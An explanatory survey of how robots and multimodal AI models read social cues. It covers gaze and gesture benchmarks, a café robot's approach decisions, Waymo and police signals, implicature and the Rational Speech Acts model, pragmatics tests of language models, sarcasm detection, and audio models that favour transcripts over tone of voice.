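A robot facing six people at a dining table may see a pointing hand and hear "could you take that?" without knowing whose hand it is or who "you" is. *GRASP* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 1,000 questions about gaze and gesture in groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 50.5% correctly, GPT-5.4 43.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 37.0%. Gemini answered 84.7% of questions about the type of gesture correctly, but only 40.3% of those about one person following another's gaze. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because Gemini also labelled the gestures and wrote the questions.

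Kim and colleagues then trained small models with a reward for mentioning the right people in their reasoning. If $P$ is the share of the people mentioned who really took part, and $R$ is the share of the participants whom the model mentioned, the reward is

$$r = P(1 + R).$$

If two out of five people are interacting, a model that lists all five has precision $P = 0.4$ and recall $R = 1$ and receives a reward of 0.8, while a model that names only the right two receives 2. Training that included this reward raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 43.0% to 52.6%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Its gains on three other social tests were under two points, so much of the improvement may be specific to this kind of question.

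GRASP also makes the task easier for models by drawing a box with an ID around each person in the video. In *Omni-MMSI*, Li, Lai and colleagues tested the effect of removing such help. The task was to work out whom a speaker meant by "you" in recordings of groups playing a social deduction game. With a prepared record of who said what and where everyone was, people got 80% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 46%. With only the raw video and sound, people got 60% and Gemini got 36%. Gemini tended to number people from left to right, then swapped their identities when one of them was hidden from view.

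As a remedy, Li and colleagues gave the system a photograph and a voice clip of each player. With these references and some extra training, a much smaller model reached 41%. A care home could collect the same references from residents who agreed, but visitors would still be a problem.

### Deciding whether to approach someone

All of these tests use other people's interactions. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) studies cues directed at a robot. For five days, a researcher posing as a student steered a rubbish bin on wheels around a university café from a corner of the room. The robot made 106 approaches, and 42 of them ended with someone throwing something away. The operator bothered people who looked busy so that the recordings would include refusals as well as welcomes.

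The team used the recordings to design a system that could make the decision itself. A small detector that needs little computing power watches for a quick turn of the head, or for the robot coming within 1.2 metres of someone who hasn't reacted. The software sends a few seconds of video to a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when one of these happens. The model generates five separate accounts of what the person did, reconciles them, and chooses whether the robot should approach, leave, or "probe", which means staying nearby and watching for a clearer sign. If the accounts conflict too much, the robot probes.

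Bu and colleagues ran this system on 30 recorded encounters. The detector cut the number of requests to the large model from 487 to 129. In the 108 usable clips where a head turn had triggered the request, the chosen action was right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on how the model reconciled its accounts. The description of what the person had done was right only 60% of the time, so in at least 14 clips the model chose the right action from a faulty description.

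One expert, who had also helped label the recordings, did the grading. The system never steered the robot in the café, and the evaluation didn't measure whether the system would have been fast enough to do so. The researchers noticed that someone whose dismissive glance had no effect would often give the robot a second one, so a live robot might do better because it would have another chance to read the signal.

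### When the gesture is an order

A traffic officer's raised palm overrides a green light. A careful driver would probably stop for a pedestrian's raised palm too, even though it doesn't override the light. A driverless car therefore has to recognise the gesture, decide whether the person has authority, and work out whether the gesture is meant for this car or the one in the next lane. It can recognise the movement in much the same way as a head turn in the café, by tracking the person's joints from frame to frame and classifying how they move. It has to judge authority from other evidence, such as a uniform or where the person is standing.

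Waymo, which runs the robotaxi service in California, has worked for years on reading traffic officers' gestures. Salon (2019) described a company video in which a car stops at a dead traffic light, identifies an officer in a yellow high-visibility jacket, and waits for the officer's signal to go. Waymo (2024) says its cars can respond in real time to hand signals from police and other emergency workers, and reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD confirmed on a closed course that the cars recognise officers' instructions. This is decent evidence that the cars have the ability, but a closed-course test can't show how often they fail in traffic.

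The best-known failure of 2026 involved no hand signals. On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while debris was cleared from the road. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a driverless Waymo edging toward a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitating, until a cruiser swerved across to close the gap. The Waymo then stayed behind with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

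Human drivers generally understand a row of patrol cars across the lanes as an order to stay back, even without a hand signal. It isn't clear from public accounts whether the Waymo failed to recognise the police cars or recognised them and treated them as slow traffic to get around. Either way, better recognition of hand signals wouldn't have helped.

Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited this incident and another in which three Waymos entered a construction closure. The construction zones seem to have mattered more, because the department's statement, quoted in Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, identified the "imminent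 hazard" as repeated driving into active work zones. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

California has also given officials a way to direct these cars without gestures. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also send an electronic request for a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. That would suit a fire or a street closure, but it would be less useful to an officer when a car is already heading for the gap. On Interstate 280, the Highway Patrol hadn't contacted Waymo.

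## What a speaker means beyond the words

A resident tells a robot, "It's cold in here." The literal meaning, which comes from the words and grammar alone, is that the temperature is low. The speaker's meaning is what she wants the listener to understand. If she is sitting beside an open window, she probably wants the robot to close it. A robot that answers "Yes, it's 17 degrees" has understood only the literal meaning.

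### Decoding a sentence and inferring an intention

The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. He proposed that listeners work it out by assuming the speaker is cooperating. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank summarise his "maxims" of cooperation as being truthful, relevant, informative and clear. The resident's remark would have little point if she wanted nothing done about the cold, so the listener looks for something she might want. A speaker can usually cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. For example, the resident can add "but leave the window, I like the air", but adding "but it's warm" would contradict what she said.

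Another philosopher, John Searle, studied indirect speech acts, in which someone performs one act by performing another. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but people use it as a request. A care-home robot would hear many of these, such as "The bin's full" or "Is anyone using that chair?" *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) divides implicatures into requests for information, requests for guidance or action, and expressions of feeling. "It's cold in here" could be any of the three, so the robot may need to explain the heating, close the window or sympathise.

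Decoding a sentence gives the same result every time, but inferring the speaker's intention also depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what situation. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, give the example "Have you done your homework?" From a stern father whose daughter is playing a video game, it means she should stop playing and do her homework. From a panicked student to her classmates, it means she hasn't done hers. A robot with a fixed rule that "It's cold in here" means "close the window" would respond correctly to a resident who wants it closed, but would also close it when a technician is reporting a broken radiator.

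### The Rational Speech Acts model

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to take the lunch trolley round again, and a nurse tells it, "Some residents have eaten." Logically, "some" is compatible with "all", but most listeners would conclude that some residents have not eaten. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out Grice's reasoning for such cases. The nurse said "some" when "all" would have been more informative. She would have said "all" if she had known it was true, and she is well informed, so not all the residents have eaten.

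The Rational Speech Acts model turns this reasoning into probabilities. It has three parts, each built on the one before. The first is a literal listener, who rules out whatever the sentence makes false and otherwise keeps their earlier beliefs. For a sentence $u$ and a possible situation $m$ with prior probability $P(m)$,

$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](m)\,P(m),$$

where $[\![u]\!](m)$ is 1 if the sentence is true in that situation and 0 if it is false. The second part is a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind. She prefers sentences that would lead the literal listener to the truth, and may also avoid ones that take more effort:

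$$S_1(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln L_0(m \mid u) - \text{cost}(u)]\big).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how consistently she picks the best sentence. With $\alpha = 1$ and no costs, she simply chooses each sentence in proportion to $L_0(m \mid u)$. The third part is a pragmatic listener, who hears the sentence and reasons back to the situation that would have led such a speaker to choose it:

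$$L_1(m \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m)\,P(m).$$

For the nurse's sentence, take two situations with equal priors, and let the only alternatives be "some" and "all".

| | Some but not all have eaten | All have eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 50% |
| Literal listener, after "some" | 50% | 50% |
| Literal listener, after "all" | 0% | 100% |
| Speaker's chance of choosing "some" | 100% | 33% |
| Pragmatic listener, after "some" | 75% | 25% |

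The 33% arises because, when everyone has eaten, "all" gives the literal listener full confidence in the truth and "some" gives only half, so the speaker prefers "all" by two to one. The pragmatic listener then compares the two ways of hearing "some":

$$L_1(\text{not all} \mid \text{"some"}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5} = 0.75.$$

The literal listener learned nothing from "some" about whether anyone was still hungry, but the pragmatic listener raised the probability that someone was from 50% to 75% just by considering what the nurse could have said instead.

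### What the model assumes

The 75% depends on the set-up. It rises to 83% if the speaker is more consistent ($\alpha = 2$). Degen works through a similar example with four cookies and treats each number eaten as a separate situation. The same method applied to four residents, with equal priors, gives a 94% chance that someone is still hungry.

The model also assumes that the nurse knows the facts and that the robot knows she does. If she has looked into only one of two dining rooms, she can't honestly say "all" whatever the truth is, so "some" leaves the listener's estimate at 50%. Goodman and Stuhlmuller (2013) showed that a speaker's limited view can cancel the "not all" inference, so a robot would need to track where the nurse has been as well as what she says.

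Another assumption is that speaker and listener have the same alternatives in mind. The inference disappears if the speaker can also say "some but not all" with no extra effort. A nurse who knew that only some residents were hungry would then usually say so outright, so a listener who hears plain "some" puts the chance that not all are hungry at 50%. If the extra effort of saying the longer sentence cuts its appeal to a quarter, that figure rises to 67%. Children's mistakes also suggest that alternatives matter. Goodman and Frank describe an experiment in which most five-year-olds accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three had jumped. One explanation is that the children can reason about speakers but don't readily think of "all" as an alternative to "some".

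A robot's prior beliefs can outweigh what a speaker's words imply. If it is three o'clock and the robot is 90% sure that everyone has had lunch, hearing that "some" have eaten leaves it only 19% confident that anyone is hungry. That seems too low, since a nurse would hardly say "some" that late unless something had gone wrong. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (2022) examines a similar conflict. Someone asks who went to a show, and the answer is "Mary did". If Peter usually goes when Mary does, the answer is evidence that he went, but it also suggests that only Mary went.

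Real speakers are also less careful than the speakers in the model. The philosopher Schwarz imagines a game in which the only possible circle is blue, but there could also be a blue square. "Circle" would identify the blue circle exactly, yet he wouldn't be surprised to hear someone call it "blue". Goodman and Frank acknowledge that speakers make errors, act egocentrically and talk under time pressure. They defend the model mainly as an account of what listeners assume about speakers, and it has predicted listeners' judgements well in simple games.

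"It's cold in here" is much harder to model than "some". The model would have to include the speaker's goal of being polite as well as informative, an extension that Goodman and Frank discuss. The modeler would also have to list what the resident might want (the window closed, a blanket, a chat) and everything she might have said instead. For open conversation that list has no obvious end, and Degen names scalability as one of the framework's main challenges.

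### Language models on written tests

Language models don't need such a list, because they learn from text how people respond to indirect remarks. The best models now do very well on short written examples. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models in English and Chinese. On indirect requests in scenarios written for the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97% in English and 100% in Chinese, and no model scored below 75% in English. On yes-or-no questions about what an indirect reply implied, Gemini scored 86% in English and 89% in Chinese.

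The researchers also tested the models and ten native speakers of each language on dialogue from two television comedies. Gemini scored above the human average on humour and irony in both languages and on flouted maxims in English, but one point below it on flouted maxims in Chinese. The samples were small, and the scripts may have been in Gemini's training data, although the researchers changed the characters' names. Most of the other models scored well below people. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, scored 47% on flouted maxims in English, compared with 79% for people.

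Most of the models' errors were literal readings, including more than 84% of those on the purpose-written indirect requests. Prompting models to think about the speaker's mental state reduced the share of errors that were literal, but in the purpose-written scenarios the remaining errors shifted toward other wrong interpretations. Models from English-speaking developers averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while Chinese models did slightly better in Chinese.

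More reasoning can make a model more literal. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, varied how long models reasoned before answering. In 30 of 40 open models, longer reasoning weakened the usual inference from "some" to "not all", from "or" to "not both", or both. GPT-5 gave the "not all" reading about 21 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. The team also cut off one small Qwen model's reasoning at successive points and made it answer. The share of "not all" readings rose from 36% to 52% early on, then fell to 1% by the end, so the model seems to have considered the ordinary reading first and rejected it later.

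The literal reading is logically sound, but it would give the robot with the lunch trolley no reason to think that anyone was waiting. Turning off reasoning wouldn't help in every case. Reasoning tended to help with indirect answers, raising the same Qwen model's accuracy on one test by 17.5 points. Contrary to the trend, DeepSeek-V4 also read "some" less literally when it reasoned.

A high score on sentences with "some" may not show much reasoning about the speaker. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, found that the best models matched people on these sentences. But two of the models got every item right without being given the sentence, apparently because they already tended to choose conclusions that began "not all". *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that testing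 only "some" and "all" can overestimate a model's ability, because the strength of the inference varies between word pairs.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also used excerpts from real telephone conversations. People recognised 78% of the implicatures and the best model 60%, while the other models in the main comparison did worse than chance. This test had only 50 items, so the gap is about nine items. Even so, natural conversation was clearly harder for the models than invented dialogue, where the best model scored 81% and people scored 91%.

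The models had more trouble when the speaker then withdrew the implicature. In one invented exchange, someone offers help and hears "I think C was looking for someone to do X", followed by "Though they must be done by now." On the telephone excerpts, people recognised the implicature and then revised it 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the best model. A robot with the same weakness might go to close the window after hearing "It's cold in here" and keep going when the resident added "but I don't mind".

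### Hearing too much

Models in Arai and Ren's test sometimes made the opposite mistake, choosing a hostile meaning where people didn't. They had to pick which of five meanings a question carried in context. On 400 difficult items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, while people averaged 88%. In one item, a younger sibling was struggling with heavy shopping and an older one confidently asked, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

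These results probably understate how well the models would do in everyday use. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers deliberately favoured items where annotators had disagreed with each other or with the meaning GPT-4o originally supplied. Better instructions also helped small models a lot, raising GPT-5 nano's score on the full set of items from 41% to 73%.

Whether a robot reads hostility into a remark matters for politeness, since people often speak indirectly to avoid giving offence. It also matters for recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. If a new carer asks a widow how her husband is, the robot needs to see both that the question hurts and that the carer didn't know he had died. A system that takes hurtful words as evidence of hurtful intent would misjudge the carer. In mock politeness, the words are courteous but the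 intention isn't, so the robot has to recognise the discourtesy despite the wording. *The Mask of Civility* (2026), which tests models' understanding of Chinese, treats mock politeness as a separate category from politeness and impoliteness.

### Drawing meaning from video

Whoever writes a test has already decided which details matter. A reader told that "a timid guest sits beside an open, drafty window" has most of the answer, while a robot has to pick the window out of everything else in the room.

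*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,455 multiple-choice questions about 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube, which average 32 seconds. The questions cover perceiving what is visible, inferring states and relationships, and predicting what would happen next or under different conditions. The best model in the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 85% on perceiving, 54% on inferring and 60% on predicting. The researchers had discarded machine-written questions that three other models all got right, so the scores understate how models would do on ordinary questions, and the drop from perceiving to inferring is more informative than either score alone.

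Models had the most trouble identifying people's relationships to each other. They often mistook a boss and an employee for colleagues, or a coach and a player for teammates. This matters for indirect requests, because "Those trays could do with clearing" is an order from the head nurse but perhaps only a complaint from a visitor.

Kong and colleagues collected human answers only for the 200 questions that models most often got wrong. People got 74% of these right, Gemini 3 Pro 46% and GPT-5.1 39%. This selection exaggerates the gap between people and models, and newer models may have narrowed it. GPT-5.1 often declined to draw conclusions from people's appearance that human viewers drew readily. That caution has advantages in a care home, where a robot that judged people's roles by their looks would sometimes insult them.

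*Social Genome* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025) recorded how people reasoned about 272 one-minute videos. Annotators answered 1,486 questions and wrote down their reasoning in 5,777 steps. They marked whether each step relied on something visible, the words or the tone of voice, and whether it needed knowledge from outside the video. About half of the steps needed outside knowledge. For example, someone who sees a raised arm as a triumphant high five is relying on knowledge of the custom.

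People answered 85% of the questions correctly, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered 74%. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but the models' written reasoning revealed a fault that the scores don't show. Most of the models couldn't process sound but still cited tones of voice. LongVA, for example, described a woman's "tone suggesting frustration" after identifying her expression as dissatisfied. A robot that invented vocal evidence like this would seem to have two independent signs of frustration when it had only one.

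### Turn-taking and the meaning of a pause

Turn-taking is how people coordinate who speaks when. In ordinary conversation, the gap between one speaker and the next is often about a fifth of a second. That is too little time to notice a silence and then plan a reply, so listeners must predict when a turn will end from its grammar, meaning and intonation. A longer gap is noticeable, and people tend to hesitate before refusing an invitation or agreeing to something reluctantly.

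Say the robot asks a resident whether she would like to go into the garden, and she says "yes" after a long pause. Suppose that 20% of people who say "yes" to this are reluctant, that 60% of the reluctant ones pause first, and that 15% of the willing ones do too. These numbers are invented, but with them the pause raises the chance that she is reluctant from 20% to 50%:

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.60}{0.20 \times 0.60 + 0.80 \times 0.15} = 0.50.$$

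Some people take longer to answer whether or not they are willing, perhaps because of dementia, poor hearing or speaking a second language. If 45% of willing residents also pause, the chance that a resident who pauses is reluctant is only 25%. The robot would do better to compare the pause with this resident's usual response time than with a general average.

Many voice systems use pauses only to decide when to reply. The simplest wait for a fixed silence, often about half a second, and treat it as the end of the speaker's turn. If a resident says "I'm fine, take it away", stops for breath, and adds "but leave the pudding", the robot may already be reaching for the tray. A longer threshold would reduce such interruptions but make every reply slower. Some newer systems predict from the words or the sound whether the speaker has finished. Full-duplex speech models listen while they talk, so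 they can murmur "mm-hm" without taking over the conversation and stop when someone interrupts.

A system can time its replies well without understanding why the resident hesitated. It could wait through her pause, then pass "yes" to the planner in a transcript that doesn't record the delay. A developer could preserve that evidence by adding the length of the pause to the transcript.

People will also interpret the robot's own pauses. If a resident asks whether she may go outside and the robot takes three seconds to compute "yes", she may hear reluctance that isn't there. Saying "let me check" would explain the delay.

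## When words, voice and face disagree

A robot spills soup on a resident's clean blouse. "Great, just what I needed," she says in a flat voice. Everyone else at the table knows she is annoyed, but a robot that relied only on her words would conclude it had done well.

Here the mismatch between words and voice shows that she means the opposite of what she said. Other mismatches have other causes, and the robot would need to respond to them differently.

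### Why people send mixed signals

A sarcastic speaker wants listeners to notice the mismatch between words and delivery. The resident uses a flat voice so that nobody will take her words literally. The robot should respond to what she means, so it should apologise and fetch a cloth.

People who mask a feeling hope nobody will notice. In *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a man on screen whose wife has amnesia and no longer recognises him. He speaks calmly, but his face shows sorrow. They attribute such conflicts to social norms, efforts to control emotion, and feelings that leak out. A resident who says "I'm fine" in a shaky voice after her visitors leave may also be masking her feelings, out of politeness or pride. If the robot announced that she sounded upset, it would expose what she was trying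 to hide. It would usually do better to accept her answer and stay within reach.

When a person has mixed feelings, their words and face may show different emotions, and both are accurate. A resident whose daughter has taken a good job abroad may be close to tears as she says "I'm so happy for her," because she is both happy and sad. A robot that tried to identify a single real emotion would miss part of what she feels.

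A robot could do the most harm by reading too much into a mismatch when it is judging whether someone is lying. If a resident looks away while telling the robot that she has taken her tablets, it should count the tablets rather than study her face. People are poor at spotting lies from behaviour. The psychologists Bond and DePaulo pooled about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

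Some mismatches mean nothing at all. Parkinson's disease, for instance, can flatten a person's voice as well as their face.

### The double bind

In 1956, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and three colleagues described a more troubling kind of contradiction, the double bind. A person receives one message, often in words, and a conflicting one, often through tone or posture, and can't obey either without disobeying the other. The relationship matters too much for them to walk away, and they can't safely point out the contradiction, whereas someone given contradictory commands usually can.

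Bateson and his colleagues described a young man in hospital, recovering from schizophrenia, who put his arm round his visiting mother's shoulders. She stiffened. When he took his arm away, she asked whether he didn't love her any more. He blushed, and she told him not to be so easily embarrassed and afraid of his feelings. The researchers proposed that repeated experiences like this help to cause schizophrenia. Later research gave that theory little support, but their description of this kind of trap is still used.

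A care-home robot could face a mild version of this conflict when a resident says "You needn't keep checking on me" in a wounded voice. If the robot stays away, she feels neglected, and if it keeps coming, it ignores what she said. Reading her emotions more accurately wouldn't tell the robot what to do, because both messages are real. To resolve this, the robot has to talk with her about the conflict, perhaps by offering to come at set times she chooses.

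The robot could also give her contradictory signals. If it says "Take all the time you need" while its gripper hovers over her tray, she can't both take her time and get out of its way.

### Where the 7-38-55 rule comes from

According to a popular rule, words carry 7% of a message, the voice 38% and the face 55%. A robot built on this rule would trust the face whenever the three disagreed. The numbers come from two small experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published with co-authors in 1967.

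In one experiment, listeners heard single words such as "thanks", "maybe" and "terrible", each in a positive, neutral or negative tone, and judged the speaker's attitude. The tone affected their judgements more than the word did. In a second experiment, participants heard the word "maybe" in different tones while they looked at photographs of faces, and judged how much the speaker liked the person she was talking to. The face had about one and a half times as much influence as the tone. Mehrabian then combined the two results into a formula for liking.

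The general rule doesn't follow from these experiments. Neither varied all three channels together, and the one with faces used a single neutral word, so what the speaker said could hardly have mattered. One word also gives a listener much less to go on than a sentence does, and stronger words or milder tones would have produced different percentages. The participants were judging liking, but a robot also needs information that tone of voice can't convey, such as which drawer the tablets are in. Mehrabian himself said the formula applies only when people are talking about their feelings or attitudes.

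Even for feelings, a formula with fixed weights has a deeper problem, because it can only add the channels up.

### Why adding up the channels fails

The example below uses invented numbers. Before the resident with soup on her blouse speaks, the robot assigns equal probability to her being pleased or annoyed.

| Chance of | If she is pleased | If she is annoyed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 0.80 | 0.10 |
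| A flat voice | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Both, if the channels are independent | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Both, as people actually speak | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A robot that treats the channels as independent multiplies the chances for each one, which amounts to adding up the evidence. The words favour "pleased" by eight to one and the voice favours "annoyed" by three to one, so the words win:

$$P(\text{pleased}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.10 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.16}{0.22} \approx 0.73.$$

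But pleased people rarely say such things in a flat voice, while for annoyed people it is a familiar way to be sarcastic. If the robot uses the chance of the combination itself, the answer reverses:

$$P(\text{annoyed}) = \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.02} \approx 0.82.$$

Both calculations fit the same figures for each channel, but they differ in how the channels relate to each other. When annoyed people use positive words, they say them flatly 90% of the time (0.09 out of 0.10), compared with 2.5% for pleased people (0.02 out of 0.80). A robot could therefore judge the words and the voice perfectly as separate channels and still misread the resident. The basic Rational Speech Acts model can't produce the sarcastic reading either, because its literal listener rules out any situation in which the sentence is false.

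As with pauses, the robot needs to know what is normal for the speaker. If a resident always speaks flatly, only his words count as evidence, and they make it 89% likely that he is pleased.

### Detecting sarcasm

Large multimodal models can in principle learn which combinations of words, voice and face signal sarcasm, because they don't use a fixed formula. In *MuSAG*, Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) tested nine models on 214 statements from four satirical German television shows. Three people judged each statement from the full video, and others judged it from the transcript, the sound or the silent picture alone. The table gives F1 scores on the 155 statements where all three judges of the full video agreed.

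| Input | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| Sound | 87.9 | 66.8 |
| Silent video | 68.6 | 59.1 |

The best model did as well as people when reading the statements but scored 21 points lower than people when listening to them. The audio also contains the words, though, and people scored less than two points higher when listening than when reading, so most of the sarcasm in these jokes must have been in the wording.

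So tone doesn't account for the whole gap in listening. On the full set of statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.7 from the transcript and 67.0 from the recording, even though the recording contained every word of the transcript. With both, it scored 86.9. Scott and colleagues reasonably conclude that models fail to make full use of the voice, but Gemini apparently got some useful information from it once it also had the words in writing.

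The models scored much lower when they were also given up to 15 seconds of the surrounding programme. The best text model fell from 83.3 to 45.6, and Gemini's score from sound fell to 53.0, close to the 52 expected from random guessing. Scott and colleagues suspect that the models lost track of which sentence to judge, even though the prompt quoted it. The neighbouring sentences were also satire, which probably made the task harder. A robot would face this problem routinely, because it hears remarks in the middle of conversations.

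The voice can also mislead. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model, on English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy. When they added the voice to the transcript, the model caught 34 sarcastic Chinese lines that it had missed, but it also started calling 43 sincere lines sarcastic. The voice helped more in English, where the model caught 23 missed lines and raised 11 new false alarms. The researchers cite evidence that models respond to a stereotype of expressive speech, with raised pitch and irregular pauses, that doesn't match how people sound when they are sarcastic. A robot with this fault might mistake an excited "Thank you, that's lovely!" for a complaint.

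Training on examples raised the model's F1 from 62.2 to 70.1 in English and from 56.3 to 80.3 in Chinese. The Chinese gain may partly reflect how stand-up comedians deliver their lines, so it may not carry over to residents talking at lunch.

Newer open models still have trouble combining channels. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, ran six of them on 650 sitcom clips. Three lost 0.07 to 0.16 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) without the soundtrack, though removing it took away the spoken words as well as the tone. In this test and two others, on news and hate speech, giving a model both the text and the video rarely beat whichever worked better alone. The two inputs led to different mistakes, and choosing correctly between the two answers each time would typically have gained 0.07. The sitcom labels are also shaky, with annotator agreement (kappa) of only 0.23 in one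 phase of the labelling and 0.59 in another.

### Following the transcript over the voice

Robot developers often send a model a transcript along with the sound. The transcript adds nothing that the sound lacks, and it can make the model rely less on the voice. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) used recordings of actors reading neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", with different emotions in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* Qwen2.5-Omni identified the emotion 34.0% of the time from the sound alone, but only 19.8% with the transcript as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, improved from 34.9% to 41.7% when the transcript was added.

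Chen and colleagues also tested models on sarcastic sitcom lines, in which the words and the voice expressed different emotions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 42.6%, but always giving the most common label would have scored 39.0%.

In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues paired recordings with text that contradicted the voice, such as cheerful text with an angry tone or a transcript that identified a woman as a man. Six audio models followed the text 78% of the time on average. The rate was lower for sarcasm, ranging from 21% to 65%. In *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025), false written descriptions cut four of seven older models to 0% accuracy at identifying emotion in speech. *DEAF* (2026) reports that models often scored above 60% on sensitivity to sound but below 20% on following the sound when text contradicted it.

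The preference for text extends beyond tone to the words themselves. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) changed one detail in the transcripts of ordinary recordings, so that a speaker might say "three cats" while the transcript read "five cats". Billa warned the models that the transcript could be wrong and told them to answer from the audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the transcript 16.6% of the time, GPT-4o 23.2% and Qwen2-Audio 63.2%. When Billa replaced the audio with an automatic transcription, the rates for Gemini and GPT-4o dropped to 1.6% and 0.9%, so these two models could follow the instruction when comparing text with text. Gemini followed the false transcript more often in Chinese (31.8%) than in English (8.1%).

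These are mostly small or older models, but their errors don't seem to come from failing to pick up the voice. Banerjee and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from the signal that reached the language model inside Qwen2-Audio. They didn't run that check on emotion, but Koduru and colleagues did something close to it in the study described earlier, where classifiers recovered the style of speech from models that often couldn't name it.

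Training probably explains much of this. Li (2025), in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, notes that most speech models are trained to get the words right, a task for which tone is largely irrelevant. Pipal and colleagues found, for example, that Google's small Gemma models transcribed English speech well but labeled no more than 2% of news clips as containing music. Human coders had found music in 72% of the full videos.

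### Mismatches that nobody engineered

Most of these experiments give a model false text, which seldom happens in real conversation. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) instead measures how far words and voice naturally diverge in existing recordings, and whether models make more mistakes when the two diverge.

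Their score places the words and the voice in the same three-dimensional space. The dimensions are valence (how pleasant), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how much in control), each running from −1 to 1. For the words, they look up each one in a published list of ratings and take the average. For the voice, a neural network estimates the three values from the sound. The distance between the two points is

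$$d = \sqrt{(v_w - v_s)^2 + (a_w - a_s)^2 + (d_w - d_s)^2},$$

where $w$ stands for the words and $s$ for the sound. If "Great, just what I needed" came out at (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) for the words and (−0.3, −0.4, 0) for the voice, the distance would be about 1.2.

Jing and Laban then fit two overlapping bell curves to the distances in a collection of recordings, one for small gaps and one for large gaps. The incongruence score of an utterance is the probability that it belongs to the large-gap curve:

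$$p = \frac{q\,L(d)}{q\,L(d) + (1 - q)\,S(d)}.$$

Here $L(d)$ and $S(d)$ are the heights of the large-gap and small-gap curves at that distance, and $q$ is the share of utterances that belong to the large-gap curve. The score needs no emotion labels, but it averages the ratings of single words, so it misses the difference between "great" and "not great". It still matched human judgement fairly well. Its correlation with two raters' verdicts on 180 acted sentences was 0.65, and the raters agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.46).

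The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-audio on acted sentences, dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, and people giving their opinions in online videos. When the model received the voice as well as the words, a rise of one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of a wrong answer by 25% for the acted sentences, 15% for *Friends* and 20% for the videos. These effects are modest. A 20% rise in the odds would take a model from being wrong 40% of the time to about 44%.

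Jing and Laban trained simple classifiers on the acted sentences, using the same six numbers that go into the score. These classifiers showed the opposite pattern and were more accurate when words and voice diverged. A mismatch can therefore be informative, as it was for the resident with soup on her blouse.

The evidence is mixed on whether audio models perceive both channels and then fail to reconcile them. Jing and Laban lean towards this explanation, arguing that if the models simply ignored the voice, a mismatch would hurt their accuracy no more with the voice than without it. The acted sentences support their view, because there a larger mismatch went with *fewer* errors when GPT-audio had only the transcript. But on the opinion videos, the effect of a mismatch was just as large (22%) when the model had only the transcript. Failure to reconcile the voice with the words can't explain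 that result, so the mismatch score must partly reflect something else that makes the sentences hard. On the *Friends* dialogue, the difference between results with and without the voice was not statistically significant.

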